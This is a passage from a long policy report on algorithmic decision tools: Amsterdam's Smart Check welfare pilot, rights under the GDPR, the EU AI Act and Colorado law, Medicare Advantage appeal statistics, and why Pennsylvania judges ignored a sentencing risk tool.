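| When did it end? | The alderman stopped it in November 2023 | Late November 2023 in two accounts; autumn 2024 in a third |

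The date of the third account, Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, conflicts with the organisation's own technical analysis, so November 2023 is almost certainly right. The research platform also has a wrong date for when the city council received the final evaluation. February 2023 was before the pilot had begun, so the year should evidently be 2024.

On performance, the journalists' account is better supported. They published their code and data, and they offer a plausible explanation for the extra investigations. More than half of the cases in the training data had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of applicants. A model trained on such data will flag too many people unless the city raises the threshold. The journalists' figures also have weaknesses, because the city ran the tests for them on data it could not legally share, and it could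 not reproduce all of its own earlier results.

Accounts also differ on what the pilot compared. Pulitzer Center describes a human reviewing each application alongside the tool, while Lighthouse Reports says the tool fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, which left nothing to compare it with at the time. With nearly 1,600 applications, some of the differences between groups could be due to chance, which may be what the city meant by "inconclusive".

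The city's favourable claims may come partly from its tests before the pilot, in which the tool was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the city's public entry for the tool, still states that the tool treats most groups more equally and judges applications better than staff. The entry lists the tool as out of use and was last changed in September 2025. It does not mention the Participation Council's advice, so a resident who relied on it would read about the expected benefits but not the objection.

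### What the council's advice caused

Both sides agree that the advice changed the tool's inputs. It is much harder to show that the advice ended the project, because the city continued for another 20 months after the council told it to stop. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said of the corrected model, "Because it was fair … we could continue the process." This suggests that the city needed only a good test result to continue, whether or not the council agreed.

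In early November 2023 Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, recommended that it stop using the tool. He argued that the tool would carry an unavoidable risk of unequal treatment and that the city had not shown it to be necessary. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for welfare, ended the pilot because the city could not be sure of preventing discrimination. He later told councillors that continuing with a biased algorithm would have been very difficult to justify. The councillors agreed with the decision on 17 April 2024.

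Openresearch.amsterdam points out that the city council's concerns reflected those of the Participation Council. But the city council could have reached its view separately, and de Zwart had been making similar arguments based on expert knowledge. The Participation Council's advice may have helped in ways that are hard to trace, for example by making it riskier for politicians to ignore bad results. If the pilot had gone well, though, the city would probably have continued. The Participation Council would still have objected that checking everyone's data was out of proportion to a small amount of fraud, and better test scores would not have resolved that objection.

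Elected politicians had even less say at the design stage. Members of the city council first heard about Smart Check in March 2023, about a year after the Participation Council had rejected it. Elisabeth IJmker, a councillor for the Green party, felt they were "being informed" rather than asked to decide. This complicates Himmelreich's view that existing democratic bodies should deal with such questions, since an advisory group of citizens discussed the tool well before the elected councillors did.

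Stopping the tool did not make the screening fair either. The city went back to caseworkers, who wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often, according to its own analysis. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called this "a decision to go back to the analog process". The city promised a report on the caseworkers' bias but has postponed it several times. Van der Vliet agreed that the old system discriminated and said the council had always said so. But the council's advice was about the tool, and the city was under no pressure to test its staff as thoroughly as it had tested the software.

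### Participation washing

Critics use the term "participation washing" for projects that benefit the designers at the participants' expense. Kim and colleagues, who take the idea from the sociologist Mona Sloane and others, add that such projects "manufacture consent" for undemocratic decisions. For example, an organisation may hold a workshop, change little and then describe its tool as the product of consultation. The participants have given up their time, and the organisation will tell anyone who complains later that it has already consulted the community.

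Smart Check only partly fits this description. The city could not claim the council's consent because the council had refused it in writing, as the city's own research platform reports. The same account concludes that citizen participation "played a crucial role" in developing the tool. That is true of the variables, but it is an odd summary when the citizens' main advice was to stop. The city treated their objection to the whole project as a list of faults to correct.

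Participation washing can be hard to tell apart from good practice. Lee and colleagues suggest that an organisation may collect people's views while keeping full control of the design, and that publicising this can build trust and make people more likely to adopt the tool. That is reasonable if the views changed something, but otherwise the organisation has gained trust without sharing any power. Readers of the organisation's report can usually tell the difference only if it lists what participants asked for, including requests the organisation turned down.

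Delgado and colleagues disagree with researchers who reply that a little influence is better than none. They think token participation can do harm when it uses people's time for someone else's benefit, strengthens those who already have power in a community, or replaces something more meaningful. A city that has held one unproductive workshop may find it easier to refuse claimants a seat on the board that approves the tool.

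Still, advice from people with no power over the decision can matter, especially when it comes early. Young argues in *Participatory AI Begin with the Most Affected People* that affected communities can direct developers towards problems that people actually have. Van der Vliet and other advocates were worried about rising living costs, the duty to document every change in a person's circumstances, and the city's distrust of claimants. De Zwart asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to benefits but had never applied. Smart Check cost about €535,000 by the city's rough estimate. If officials had asked claimants in 2019 how to spend that money, they might have heard these ideas before they had a project to defend.

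Even then, officials could have ignored the answers, and advisers who expect this have to decide whether to stay. The Participation Council stopped taking part after about six months. Leaving made its opposition clear, but the council then had no part in deciding how to correct the bias the city found in May 2022. Kim and colleagues want researchers to record such refusals because the refusals show which communities distrust a project and why. Where a law requires consultation, a record would also show whether the authority had answered the objections.

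The Participation Council no longer exists. On 12 December 2023, a few weeks after the alderman stopped the pilot, the city's executive proposed repealing the regulation that had established it, and the city council repealed it in 2024, according to the official notice (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). The timing alone does not show that the repeal was connected to Smart Check. If the city plans another tool for screening welfare applicants, it will have to consult other people.

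## What the law gives affected people: notice, consultation and appeal

An organisation that uses a tool cannot repeal people's rights under national or European law, whereas Amsterdam could abolish its Participation Council by repealing a local regulation. These rights may give people real control over a decision or only information about it. The table compares rights under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and AI Act with the appeal system in Medicare Advantage and a new Colorado law.

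| Right or duty | Who holds it, and against whom | When | What it can change | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human review of an automated decision (GDPR, Article 22) | Decision subject, against the organisation that decided | After the decision | The decision | Applies |
| Consultation during a data protection assessment (GDPR, Article 35) | People whose data the organisation will use, or their representatives | Before use | The plan, if the organisation agrees | Applies |
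| Notice to workers (AI Act, Article 26) | Workers and their representatives, against the employer | Before use | Nothing directly | Starts 2 December 2027 |
| Notice to decision subjects (AI Act, Article 26) | Decision subject, against the deployer | No exact time | Nothing directly | Starts 2 December 2027 |
| Fundamental rights assessment (AI Act, Article 27) | No individual; the deployer reports to a public authority | Before first use | The deployer's plan | Starts 2 December 2027 |
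| Explanation of a decision (AI Act, Article 86) | Decision subject, against the deployer | After the decision | Nothing directly | Little practical effect before 2 December 2027 |
| Medicare Advantage appeal | Patient, against the insurer | After a refusal | The refusal | Applies |
| Data correction and human review (Colorado) | Consumer, against the deployer | After an unfavourable decision | The data and the decision | Starts 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit delays it |

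### The GDPR and the word "solely"

Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since 2018, generally bars organisations from letting software alone make decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, such as refusing a loan. Where the law does allow this, the person affected can give their view, contest the decision and ask for a human to step in. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) quotes the legal scholar Margot Kaminski, who calls this "a right to an opportunity to be heard".

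However, Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, and an AI-supported decision has a human decision-maker. If a caseworker spends ten seconds approving a refusal that Avola recommended, the city can argue that a human decided and that the article does not apply.

In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The score's actual influence on the decision therefore matters, as well as the lender's formal authority to make it. But an applicant who is refused a loan still has to show how heavily the lender relied on the score, and the lender has most of the evidence.

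Organisations that make automated decisions must also provide "meaningful information about the logic involved", as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains. The GDPR's preamble goes further and mentions an explanation of the particular decision. Scholars have long disputed whether this creates a right to such an explanation, since a preamble is not itself binding.

### What the AI Act adds, and when

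The AI Act covers many people whom Article 22 leaves out, because its duties apply even when a tool only assists a human. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers of high-risk systems must inform people who are subject to AI-assisted decisions. Employers must also inform workers and their representatives before using such a system on them. The BioButton nurses' contract gave them more than this, because it required managers to discuss the device with them. For police and other law enforcement, a separate data protection directive governs notice, according to the copy of the Act on SpringLex.

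Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires some deployers to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before they use it. These deployers include public authorities and companies that assess creditworthiness or set insurance prices, according to *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, an introduction to the Act. The deployer must describe the people the system will affect and the specific harms it may cause them.

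Article 86 of the EU AI Act lets a person affected by a decision ask the deployer to explain the AI tool's role in it and the decision's main elements. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) sets out the conditions. The system must be on the Act's high-risk list, which includes tools for credit scoring, border control and public administration, but the list's second category, critical infrastructure, is excluded. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider these harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

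Article 86 does not require the deployer to reconsider its decision. An applicant might learn from the explanation that an out-of-date record caused the refusal of a benefit, but would need another right, such as an appeal to a court, to get the benefit.

Most of these duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed Articles 26 and 27 to 2 December 2027 for systems on the high-risk list. The start date for Article 86, the right to an explanation, is less clear. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) notes that the August date still holds for provisions without their own date, and Article 86 has none. But the EU also postponed the rules for classifying systems as high-risk. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* concludes that the right to an explanation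 will in practice follow the later date.

The Act's high-risk rules will cover a system already on the market before December 2027 only if its design later changes significantly. Tools for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. If the Act covers Avola, which is doubtful for a rule engine, the city may have until 2030 to tell applicants about the tool. A bank could keep using an older, unchanged credit model indefinitely without these duties, although the GDPR would still apply.

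The European Parliament and Council attribute the delay to late technical standards and to member states that were slow to set up regulators. These are reasonable grounds for postponing rules on testing and documentation, but weaker grounds for postponing notice, because a city does not need a technical standard to say in a refusal letter that the caseworker used a tool. The city may need guidance on whether the law treats that tool as high-risk, but it could disclose the tool's use without that guidance.

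The Omnibus also changed how public bodies that protect fundamental rights get documents about AI systems. They can ask the national regulator, which must obtain the documents from the provider or deployer if necessary. This might help an ombudsman who can't tell how developers tested a tool like Avola. But a municipal ombudsman may not count as one of these public bodies, and there will be little to request until deployers are required to write the documents.

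### Required and optional consultation

In *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance*, Kaminski and Malgieri (2025) describe how privacy and AI law has recently turned towards involving affected groups as well as protecting individuals. They find that much of this law encourages participation but does not require it.

| Rule | Who may take part | Is it compulsory? | Who decides |
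|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 35 | People whose data the organisation will use, or their representatives | Yes, "where appropriate" | The organisation |
| AI Act, Article 27 | Representatives of affected groups, independent experts, civil society | No | The deployer |
| AI Act, Article 67 | Members of an advisory forum, including civil society and academics | Yes, the forum must exist | EU and national authorities |
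| AI Act, Article 95 | Civil society, trade unions and consumer groups, under codes of conduct | No | Developers and deployers that adopt a code |
| Seattle surveillance ordinance | A seven-member community working group | Yes | The city council |

Of the EU rules in the table, only the GDPR duty obliges an organisation to ask affected people about a particular project, but official guidelines suggest that a simple survey could be enough. Kaminski and Malgieri add that many organisations do not have to carry out an assessment, and regulators do not check every assessment.

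The Omnibus may weaken consultation further. Deployers can now avoid duplicate work by copying relevant parts of their data protection assessment into the fundamental rights assessment. The EU's AI Office will also provide a template questionnaire and an automated tool for filling it in. For example, a city that surveyed benefit applicants about their data could reuse the answers without asking anyone about wider effects, such as what a wrongful refusal does to an applicant's children.

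The European Commission must choose members of the AI Act's advisory forum who have "recognised expertise in the field of AI", so someone whose family lost benefits because of a faulty tool might not qualify. In Oakland, California, the by-laws of the city's privacy commission balance expertise with residents' experience. They encourage the mayor to appoint people such as lawyers, auditors and security specialists, but at least six of the nine members must live in the city.

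Seattle's ordinance provides stronger control by requiring city departments to get the city council's approval before they acquire surveillance technology. A working group assesses each request for its effects on civil liberties and marginalised communities. At least five of the group's seven members must represent organisations that serve or defend groups historically subject to disproportionate surveillance. The working group can't block a purchase itself, but the council has its assessment when it votes.

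American police departments have many similar boards, which are usually advisory and short of money. Julian Clark and Barry Friedman, whose national study Kaminski and Malgieri cite, came to question whether many of them were useful. Kaminski's *Voices In, Voices Out* extends the criticism to several recent laws, none of which adequately gives affected people the information and expertise they need to take part. For example, a claimants' group may have a legal right to comment on a risk model but no money to pay someone who can test it.

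### Appeals in Medicare Advantage and a new law in Colorado

When a Medicare Advantage insurer refuses to approve care in advance, the patient or doctor can appeal to the insurer. If the insurer upholds its refusal, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer. Since January 2026, insurers have had to decide standard requests within seven days instead of 14. They must also give specific reasons for refusals, according to California Insider.

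A patient appealing a refusal does not have to prove that software influenced it, because the appeal concerns whether the plan should cover the care. This is an advantage over Article 22 of the GDPR, since patients and insurers may disagree about whether a person or the software made the decision, as they do over nH Predict. But a successful appeal corrects only one refusal, and the insurer can keep using the tool in the same way.

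Colorado's law is closer to the AI Act. The governor signed it in May 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the company x.AI delays it, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). It covers tools that "materially influence" important decisions about consumers, so it can still apply when a human makes the decision.

Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, the deployer has 30 days after an unfavourable decision to describe the tool's role in plain language. Consumers can also see their personal data, have factual errors corrected and request meaningful human review. These rights go further than Article 86, which gives a refused applicant only an explanation. The state's attorney general enforces the law.

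Colorado's new law replaced a 2024 act and dropped the duty that act would have placed on companies to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). Individual review is a poor substitute for that duty, because discrimination often shows only when someone compares many decisions. Amsterdam found the bias in Smart Check by testing it on groups of applicants, and no single applicant could have found it from a refusal letter.

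### How many errors appeals correct

Suppose an organisation wrongly refuses 1,000 people. It properly notifies 90% of them, 12% of those appeal, and 80% of the appeals succeed. Appeals then correct about 86 of the wrong refusals (1,000 × 0.90 × 0.12 × 0.80). The other 914 stand, even though most appeals succeed.

Better notice would help only a little unless it also led more people to appeal. If the organisation notified everyone, appeals would correct 96 errors, and if every appeal also succeeded, they would correct 120. If the share who appeal doubled instead, with notice and success at their original rates, appeals would correct about 173.

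The latest full figures for Medicare Advantage show a similar result. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) reports that insurers wholly or partly refused 4.1 million requests that year. Patients or doctors appealed 11.5% of these refusals, and insurers wholly or partly reversed 80.7% of those appealed, or about 93 reversals per 1,000 refusals. The appeal rate is a share of all refusals, including those where the patient never received or understood the letter, so the calculation needs no separate step for notice.

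KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports a lower success rate of 67% for appeals in 2025. If the appeal rate stayed at 11.5%, insurers would have reversed about 77 of every 1,000 refusals on appeal. The 2025 data cover only standard requests to the largest insurers and do not include an appeal rate, so the difference between the two years may not be a real decline.

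These figures cover all refusals, made with or without AI tools, and insurers do not have to report the two kinds separately. A bill in Congress would require Medicare Advantage insurers to report how many requests they approved or refused with the help of technology such as AI.

The figures also mix rightful and wrongful refusals. Appeals reveal little about the 885 refusals in every 1,000 that nobody challenges, because people with strong cases may be more likely to appeal. The next table shows how much this matters, assuming that every reversal corrected an error and that insurers were right to uphold the other refusals that people appealed.

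| Share of unchallenged refusals that were wrong | Wrongful refusals that stand, per 1,000 refusals | Share of all errors that appeals correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 100% |
| 10% | 89 | 51% |
| 30% | 266 | 26% |
| 80.7% (the same as among appeals) | 714 | 11.5% |

Appeals could therefore be correcting nearly all the errors or only about one in nine, and the published figures aren't enough to tell which. It is also uncertain whether every reversal corrects an error. KFF points out that an insurer may reverse a refusal because the doctor has since sent a missing document, in which case the refusal may have been reasonable given the information available at the time.

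### Nursing homes and the 95% reversal rate

Rates also vary by type of care. The inspector general of the US health department studied requests for care after a hospital stay. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) summarises the results. The last column of the table is the appeal rate multiplied by the reversal rate.

| Type of care | Requests that insurers refused | Refusals that patients or doctors appealed | Appeals that led to approval | Reversals per 1,000 refusals |
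|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | 171 |
| Inpatient rehabilitation facility | 54% | 31% | 43% | 133 |
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 130 |

The nursing facility figures come from June 2024 and cover 19 insurers with about 86% of Medicare Advantage members, according to PALTmed (2026), a professional association. The title of the inspector general's own report, *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (HHS OIG), refers to "concerns about initial denials". PureSource News gives a reversal rate of 97% for refusals by naviHealth, the developer of nH Predict. These refusals concerned admission to a facility rather than the length of a stay, so this rate does not show how accurate nH Predict is.

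A 95% reversal rate suggests that insurers routinely refuse care they should approve, but KFF offers another possible explanation. An insurer that upholds a refusal faces an independent review, and losing that review hurts its public quality rating. It may therefore reverse refusals for the few patients who appeal, whether or not it thinks they are right. Under either explanation, patients who accept a refusal are worse off than similar patients who appeal.

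Winning an appeal also doesn't undo the delay. For these three types of care, a first refusal held up treatment by five to six days on average. A patient might spend that time in a hospital bed, often paying a daily charge, or go home without the care a doctor had ordered.

### Reviewing more refusals

Automatic review would remove the need to appeal, but it would be expensive. An independent check of every Medicare Advantage refusal would have meant 4.1 million reviews in 2024, almost nine times the number of appeals. Reviewers would also need new information, because if they looked only at the original record, they could overlook the same outdated entry or missing document as the first decision-maker.

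The existing automatic review starts only after a patient has appealed and lost, so it does not directly help anyone who accepts the first refusal. The inspector general's office has suggested that it may still improve insurers' own reviews, because insurers know an outsider will check the refusals they uphold. In 2025, insurers reversed 67% of appealed refusals in Medicare Advantage. The rates were lower in the two markets without automatic outside review, at 47% in Medicaid plans for people on low incomes and 43% in plans from the federal insurance marketplace.

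That comparison fits the suggestion but is weak evidence for it. The three markets serve different people, and reversal rates vary more between insurers in the same market than between markets. In Medicare Advantage, Kaiser Permanente reversed 40% of appealed refusals and Centene more than 90%. UnitedHealth reversed 81% in its Medicaid plans, even though they had no automatic outside review.

A cheaper approach would be for independent reviewers to examine a random sample of 1,000 refusals that nobody had appealed and estimate the error rate to within about three percentage points. This would correct few errors, but it would supply the figure missing from the table above. A regulator could then order a full review of the kinds of refusal that were most often wrong in the sample.

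Advocates could help more people appeal. If they doubled the appeal rate to 23% and half of the additional appeals succeeded, reversals would rise from 93 to about 150 per 1,000 refusals. At the 2024 volume, that would mean about 470,000 extra appeals a year, and someone would have to pay for the advocates, the doctors' paperwork and the insurers' reviewers. Advocates could sensibly start with nursing facility refusals, since 82% of them go unchallenged and almost every appeal against them succeeds.

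Kaminski and Malgieri propose a group right to contest an AI system. Affected people could challenge its results together, and a successful challenge could change the system's design or end its use. If Avola applied a rule wrongly, one collective complaint could get the rule corrected for every applicant, including those who had not complained, whereas individual appeals would leave the rule in place.

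Such complaints are slow, and the group needs experts, data and lawyers before it can prove a pattern. The families suing UnitedHealth may wait about four years for a trial. Members of a group can also disagree about what they want, as when one claimant wants the city to stop using a tool and another would accept a corrected version that processes applications faster. A law that created a group right would have to settle who may speak for the group and what happens to members who disagree. It would also need to leave individual appeals in place, because a patient who needs a nursing facility next week can't wait for a collective case to finish.

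## Why decision-makers use a tool or ignore it

Some tools have no effect on decisions, although laws on notice and explanation are written as if they do. Pennsylvania spent almost ten years developing a risk tool for sentencing, and most of the judges who later spoke to a researcher about it ignored its recommendations.

### Installed, consulted and followed

*Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* separates an organisation's choice to deploy a tool from a decision-maker's choice to consult it regularly. Reliance comes after both, and is the rate at which people replace their own first judgement with the tool's output. Each stage needs its own measure, because an organisation can install a tool that its staff never open, and staff can read a tool's output without changing any decisions.

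| Stage | How to measure it | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The tool is installed | Contracts, public registers, software records | Nobody may be using it |
| People consult it | Usage logs, observation, interviews | An open page may go unread, and people may misreport their habits |
| It changes decisions | Comparing decisions made with and without it, or a person's judgement before and after seeing it | People may agree with a tool whose advice made no difference |

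A tool becomes part of routine work only at the last stage, which is also the hardest to measure. The randomised bail trial in Dane County measured it, but few organisations run such trials of their own tools.

### The Pennsylvania tool

A 2010 state law required the Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing to adopt a risk tool for judges. The tool, called the Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument, took effect on 1 July 2020. It adds up points for facts such as age, gender, past convictions and the current offence to give a score from 0 to 18. Under the Pennsylvania Code's *Preliminary provisions*, a score below 5 means low risk of another conviction within three years, and 12 or more means high risk. About 18% of offenders fall into the low group and 4% into the high group.

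The judge sees neither the score nor the group. The standard sentencing form shows "Additional Information Recommended" for people at low or high risk and no recommendation for everyone else. The extra information is usually a pre-sentence report on the offence and the person's character. The commission hoped that these reports would help judges identify people who could receive an alternative sentence, such as boot camp or a supervised treatment programme.

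For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 15 criminal court judges in five counties, along with probation officers and commission staff. The paper reports 23 interviewees, but the groups it lists add up to 22. Pruss also paid two members of a community organisation, one of whom had been in prison, to help shape the questions. One of the two members feared that the tool would make judges more likely to ignore the circumstances of the people they sentenced.

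Most judges ignored the tool. Only two said they consulted it regularly, and neither could recall a case where it had affected their decision to order a report. The commission's own analysis also found no change in how often judges ordered reports after the tool was introduced.

Judges most often ignored the tool because they did not find it helpful. Some ordered a report in every trial case, some only in serious cases and some almost never, and none wanted to change their practice. Nearly half saw little value in the reports themselves, because in many counties a judge could get the same information by talking to the defendant.

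Many judges also knew little about the tool. Several asked Pruss to show them where the recommendation appeared on what one called "the world's least user-friendly form". Another did not believe that the county had such a tool and phoned a supervising judge during the interview to check. The commission had planned six months of training from January 2020, but the pandemic disrupted it. More training might not have helped much, because judges may not give it their full attention. One judge answered Pruss's questions while attending an online course.

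About half the judges objected that a formula leaves out a person's humanity. Others worried about racial bias, or thought experienced judges did better without a tool. Pruss treats these doubts as secondary because they mostly came up later, when the interviews turned to other concerns.

Only 15 of the 86 judges Pruss approached took part. Judges with an interest in risk tools were probably more likely to agree, and some declined because they knew nothing about this one, so judges who didn't take part may use it even less. Pruss has campaigned against the use of such technology and says so in the paper. But the figures on how often judges order reports come from the commission, which had no reason to make its own tool look ineffective.

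### How opponents changed it

The Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing published five versions of the tool between April 2015 and July 2019. According to the commission, the April 2018 version would have required judges in many felony cases to consider a summary of the person's risk. From 2017 to 2019 the commission received more than 100 public testimonies, nearly all hostile. *Legitimacy and Risk Assessment at Sentencing* (Goldrosen and Strange, 2025) identifies procedural fairness, racial bias, gender discrimination and due process among the main concerns. Probation officers worried that they would have to write the extra reports.

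The table shows what the Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing changed in response to the public, outside reviewers and lawyers. Most of the details come from the commission's *Proposed Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument* (2019).

| Feature | Earlier version | Objection | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the tool predicts | Another arrest | Arrests partly reflect racial profiling | Another conviction |
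| Scale for crimes against a person | Included | Such crimes are rare, so the scale gave too many false alarms | Removed |
| Score that counts as high risk | 10 or more | Almost half the people in the high-risk group did not reoffend | 12 or more |
| What the judge sees | Risk group, the factors behind it and reoffending rates | A label could prejudice the judge | A recommendation to get more information |

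The last change came from the state bar association. Its delegates voted unanimously against the tool, but suggested that it might do some good if judges never saw the results and probation offices prepared reports on their own initiative. The commission hid the results from judges, but a judge who wanted a report still had to ask for one.

According to the ACLU of Pennsylvania, a civil liberties group that mobilised more than a thousand members against the tool, the commission also made a late decision to drop its plan for probation officers to do a second risk assessment of everyone in the low-risk and high-risk groups. Each of these changes answered a reasonable objection, but together they left judges with a recommendation and no explanation for it.

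The commission also rejected advice from students at Carnegie Mellon University who reviewed the tool and recommended removing gender from it. The commission kept gender because women reoffend less often than men, and without it the share of women in the high-risk group would have risen from 7.9% to 14%.

The ACLU still objected that the high-risk label was right only about half the time, "no better than a coin toss". In the commission's figures, 52% of people with that label reoffended (11,947 of 22,914). Only about a third of all the people in the data reoffended, so assigning the high-risk label by coin toss would have been right about a third of the time. The tool was better than chance, but about 48 of every 100 people it labelled high-risk did not reoffend. That would matter a great deal if judges took the label as a reason for a longer sentence. The higher threshold should reduce the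 error rate.

### Free to ignore it

The final recommendation is advisory, so a judge may disregard it. But the judge must consider any report that arrives. In every case with a recommendation, the Pennsylvania Code's *Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument standards* also require the court to record on the form whether it received and considered additional information.

Treating that record as a measure of use would overstate the tool's influence. The commission found that judges ordered reports in just under a third of all cases. If they ignored the recommendation and kept ordering reports at that rate, nearly a third of the forms would still record that the court had considered additional information. The commission expected about 9,750 recommendations a year, so roughly 3,000 of them could look like successes even if no judge had read them.

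The tool still appears on the Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing's *Risk Assessment* page, which mentions no repeal. A bill, the Pennsylvania General Assembly's *Pennsylvania 2019 HB1799 Introduced* (2019), would have abolished the duty to have such a tool, but that duty remains in the 2026 text of the Pennsylvania Statutes' *Adoption of risk assessment instrument*. The Commission's *Reports and Publications* page also lists a revalidation of the tool. Revalidation normally checks whether scores still predict reoffending, which they can do even if nobody reads them.

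### Virginia judges and the shortage of alternatives

Virginia gives its judges a more direct recommendation. It was the first state to build a risk tool into its sentencing guidelines, and a low score makes people convicted of drug and property offences eligible for an alternative sentence. Garrett and Monahan (2020), in *Judging Risk*, found that 46% of the people assessed in 2016 scored as low-risk, and 42% of those received an alternative sentence.

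The 42% in Virginia measures how often judges' sentences agreed with the tool, so it does not by itself show that they used their tool far more than judges in Pennsylvania did. Some of the people who received an alternative sentence would have received one without any tool. Garrett and Monahan found wide variation between judges and between court circuits, which suggests that much depended on who was deciding and where.

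They also surveyed the judges. A strong majority thought that sentencing should take the risk of reoffending into account, but a sizeable minority disliked using a tool for this. One judge reported paying little attention to the worksheets and added, "I also don't go to psychics." A strong majority also said that their area lacked adequate alternatives to prison. A judge may therefore believe a low risk score and still have nowhere but prison to send the person. Better training would not solve that problem, because the alternatives need funding.

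### What other professions weigh up

*Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* draws on 16 interviews: six in medicine, four in journalism, four in public health and welfare, and two in law. Participants weighed not only the effects on other people but also their own professional experience, their opinion of the tool and the consequences for themselves. The study is most informative where it compares the same use of AI in different fields.

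One such use is searching and sorting large collections of documents with software. Journalists, lawyers and public officials had adopted this software, but doctors seldom had, although it could save them a lot of time reading patients' histories. The lawyers were convinced that it made their research easier, whereas the doctors were unsure what it would add. Fear of blame does not explain the difference. Some doctors worried about malpractice claims, and one participant did not want instructions from a tool "unless they're going to take the liability away". But lawyers used the software even though they can also get into serious trouble if it misses a document or exposes a client's secrets.

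Participants were also more willing to trust output they could check. A public health worker who asks AI for a spreadsheet formula can see right away whether it works, but a risk score can't be checked that way. One legal expert pointed out that a defence attorney can cross-examine a probation officer who predicts reoffending, but can't question a score. In medicine, where doctors are used to discussing difficult cases with colleagues, some participants preferred chatbots to tools that give a single recommendation.

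These interviews are more useful for suggesting explanations than for testing them. Five of the 16 participants were mainly researchers, and no judges appear to have taken part. The legal expert made the claim that judges fear a wrong decision could hurt them in an election.

*Designing human resource management systems in the age of AI* (Tinguely, Lee and He, 2023) predicts that personnel staff and employees will readily accept AI for simple, routine tasks, because the stakes are low, people can compare the results with many earlier decisions, and staff don't base their professional pride on such tasks. It predicts the least acceptance when AI makes unusual and complex decisions without a human. The paper is an essay and doesn't test these predictions, but it cites a 2018 study in which employees distrusted algorithmic decisions on hiring and performance while generally accepting those on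 schedules. It also cites evidence that people are more likely to accept an algorithm when respected peers have helped to design and test it, much as physicians and nurses promoted Sepsis Watch at Duke.

Contrary to this pattern, Pennsylvania's judges did not welcome their tool, even though ordering a report is a fairly simple and routine step. Most did not feel threatened by help with it, but they did not need the help either. The type of task may predict whether people will tolerate a tool, but not whether they will find it useful.

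### A little control over the answer

People sometimes reject a tool that would help them. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey showed in 2015 that people tend to abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even if it outperforms a human. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), they tested a remedy. Participants predicted how high school students had ranked on a standardised maths test and could earn more for accuracy. They chose between their own judgement and a statistical model, which the researchers told them was wrong by an average of 17.5 percentile points.

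Only about a third of participants chose to use the model when they would have to accept its predictions unchanged, compared with about three-quarters when they could adjust each prediction by up to 10 points. In a second experiment, just under half chose the model when they could not adjust it, compared with around 70% when they could, whether the limit was 10, 5 or 2 points. Participants who could make adjustments also predicted more accurately overall, because more of them used the model, which was more accurate than they were.

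Letting people make small adjustments to a tool's output is an easy way to get them to use a good tool, but it could also make them comfortable with a bad one. An adjustment of 2 points hardly matters when the average error is 17.5. A bank could let its staff change each loan score very slightly and then describe the decisions as the staff's own, although they would have gained almost no authority.

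The experiments also differ from a court in ways that limit what they can explain. Participants had to make a prediction and earned money if it was accurate. The Pennsylvania judges had far more control because they could ignore the tool altogether, but they were not trying to make a prediction and were not paid for accuracy. Two more recent field studies, the Utah bail trial and Wildeman's study of child welfare workers, also show that freedom to depart from a tool doesn't guarantee its use. Neither study varied how much control people had, so they do not contradict the experiments.

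### Discretion, blame or lack of use

With few exceptions, judges reported following the state's sentencing guidelines, which restrict them much more than the tool's suggestion to order a report. This suggests that they weren't ignoring the tool to protect their discretion, since they would then have resisted the guidelines even more strongly. Pruss also cites research by Sarah Brayne and Angèle Christin, who found that police and court staff resisted a tool most when managers could use it to monitor them, but nobody was using the Pennsylvania tool in this way.

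Interviews may still understate how much discretion matters. Nine judges told Pruss that judges dislike being told what to do, but none of the nine thought this applied to them. It is also more respectable to call a tool useless than to admit that it hurts one's pride. One judge was more direct, saying they were "elected to be a judge, not a robot".

Fear of blame can give judges a reason to follow a risk score, whether it is high or low. A judge who releases someone with a high score may look reckless if that person commits another crime, while a low score gives a lenient judge some defence. In Pennsylvania the form shows no score, so judges risked little blame by ignoring the recommendation and gained little protection by following it. This may help explain why judges were under no pressure to use the tool, but it does not explain why so many found it worthless. Showing the score to the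 public would probably make judges pay more attention to it, including when it is wrong.

The best explanation is that the tool added nothing useful. This would explain why even strong supporters of risk assessment made little use of it. Some of them worked in counties where reports already included a more detailed assessment, which one judge preferred because "it's shinier and faster". More than half the judges wanted other information, such as the effects of different sentences on reoffending. A hospital may drop a device for similar reasons, as UC Davis did with the BioButton.

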